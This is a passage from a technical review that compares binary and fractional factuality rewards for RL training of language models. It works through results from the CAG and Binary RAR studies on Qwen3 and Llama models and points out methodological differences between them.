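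Luo and colleagues include all three parts of the Meta reward in their formula but don't give the weights, which had a large effect on claim counts and win rates in the Meta study. The CAG paper also omits the KL penalty's weight, the number of training steps, the verifier and the training questions for both rewards. Its GRPO equations match the Binary RAR study's, including the division by the standard deviation, so even this baseline combines the Meta reward with a different version of GRPO from the Meta study's.

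### The CAG retest

Luo and colleagues tested five models on Alpaca-Fact, Biography, FAVA and the hard parts of FactBench and Factory. Their main measure is F1@K, and they call recall "helpfulness". The table gives averages over the five sets before training, after training with the VeriScore reward, and after training with the binary reward, in that order.

| Model | F1@K | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
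| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 / 59.93 / 59.73 | 55.09 / 55.51 / 54.92 | 74.97 / 73.41 / 73.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 / 65.16 / 65.76 | 60.24 / 60.30 / 62.68 | 79.44 / 78.04 / 76.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 / 69.15 / 68.48 | 62.72 / 64.94 / 63.84 | 79.89 / 81.08 / 80.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 / 59.47 / 60.08 | 56.39 / 54.43 / 54.59 | 63.23 / 73.47 / 74.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 / 67.95 / 68.10 | 62.90 / 63.02 / 62.61 | 67.70 / 80.61 / 81.02 |

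For every model, the F1 scores after training with the two rewards differed by less than 0.7 points. The binary reward scored higher in 15 of the 25 combinations of model and test set, a split that could easily be chance. Neither reward improved the two smaller Qwen models much, and both slightly lowered the 4B model's score.

Average precision differs by more than about one point only for Qwen3-8B, where the binary reward leads by 2.4 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from Factory, where the model had 67.6% precision and 73.1% recall with the binary reward, compared with 56.9% and 84.3% with VeriScore. The binary reward therefore made the model more accurate but led it to give fewer supported claims, as the formulas would predict. This pattern didn't appear for the other four models.

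The Llama results are harder to explain. Both rewards raised F1 by more than six points for the 8B model, but precision hardly changed, so the gain came from recall. For the 3B model, precision fell by about two points. The detail term could explain the higher recall with the VeriScore reward, but not with the binary reward, where an extra claim never raises the expected score.

On Factory, binary training raised Llama-3.1-8B's recall from 59.8% to 82.9% and lowered its precision from 58.9% to 50.8%. These averages imply that the model made roughly 60% more claims per answer. In the Binary RAR study, a binary reward cut the number of claims in biographies by more than half.

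Since both rewards changed the Llama models in nearly the same way, the cause may be something the two runs shared. Luo and colleagues first fine-tuned the Llama models to reason before answering, which the Qwen models already did. The paper doesn't make clear whether the Llama models' starting scores were measured before or after this fine-tuning. If they were measured before, some of the gain could be due to the fine-tuning rather than to either reward.

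### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in metrics may not explain why the two studies' results differ, because both report precision and both tested Qwen3-8B on Biography. The CAG study also uses F1@K, which gives credit for more supported claims and so could hide the benefit of cutting false ones.

| Qwen3-8B, precision on Biography | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
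| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary RAR study | 23.8% | 48.3% | 54.2% |
| CAG study | 30.7% | 29.7% | 29.6% |

Precision more than doubled with both rewards in the Binary RAR study and fell slightly with both in the CAG study. The choice of metric can't explain this difference, which also appears in F1. Based on the Binary RAR study's average claim counts, F1@20 with the binary reward rose from an estimated 0.35 to about 0.51, and F1@26 from about 0.31 to 0.43. In the CAG study, F1 on Biography rose from 39.90 to 40.05.

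The two studies therefore disagree more about whether either reward works on Qwen3 than about which is better. The simplest explanation is that training changed the Qwen models very little in the CAG study. Too few steps, a strong KL penalty or a low learning rate could each have caused this, and the paper reports none of these settings for the two baselines. In that case, the similar scores are not evidence that the rewards work equally well.

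Luo and colleagues drew the training questions for their own method from ELI5. If they also used these questions to train with the two rewards, the models had little practice with the obscure names and dates that cause errors in biographies. The Binary RAR team took its training questions from WildChat.

The CAG study used GPT-5 to check claims in its final test, while the Binary RAR study used GPT-4.1 to extract claims and GPT-4.1 mini to verify them. This could explain some of the difference between the starting scores of 30.7% and 23.8%. The precision scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the hard part of Factory differ far more. The CAG study reports 58.9% before reinforcement learning, while the Meta study reports 22.2% for the original model and 26.6% after fine-tuning. On the other four shared test sets, the CAG scores are only five or six points above those of Meta's fine-tuned model. A more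 lenient verifier raises scores, but it is unlikely to have erased a 30-point gain on Biography.

Each team compared its own method with the alternatives and found that its own did best overall. The Binary RAR team describes tuning the KL penalty only for the binary reward. Luo and colleagues describe searching for the best setting of their own method, but no tuning for the two rewards. Their method trains the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and build the answer from the reliable steps. GPT-5 wrote the example answers for training and also checked the final answers, which may have given the method a further advantage.

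The CAG study also doesn't show whether the VeriScore reward harms general answers, because it has no AlpacaEval or ArenaHard scores and F1@K doesn't penalise supported facts that are irrelevant to the question.

### Other comparisons in a single setup

Amatya and colleagues trained models with the Meta reward and with the rewards of two other methods, KnowRL and FAITH, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fractional versus binary scoring. KnowRL's reward has terms for format, factuality and an overall verdict, but only the verdict had any effect on open questions. The model never wrote the tags that the format term requires, and the factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which ordinary questions don't come with. The FAITH reward gave credit for brevity. A difference in scores between these methods could therefore come from the inactive terms or the credit for brevity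 rather than from how the reward treats errors.

*From Refuse to Richness* also compares several rewards under shared training settings. Each reward gives −0.2 to a response without a reasoning section, and two judge models score the final answers. The baseline with a yes-or-no factuality check keeps the detail and relevance terms, so it is close to a binary version of the Meta reward. However, the study compares this baseline with rubrics, which also change how the reward measures coverage. The training program uses dynamic sampling, which usually discards groups in which every answer has the same score. This would reduce one of the main drawbacks of binary scoring, so the results may not carry over to ordinary GRPO.
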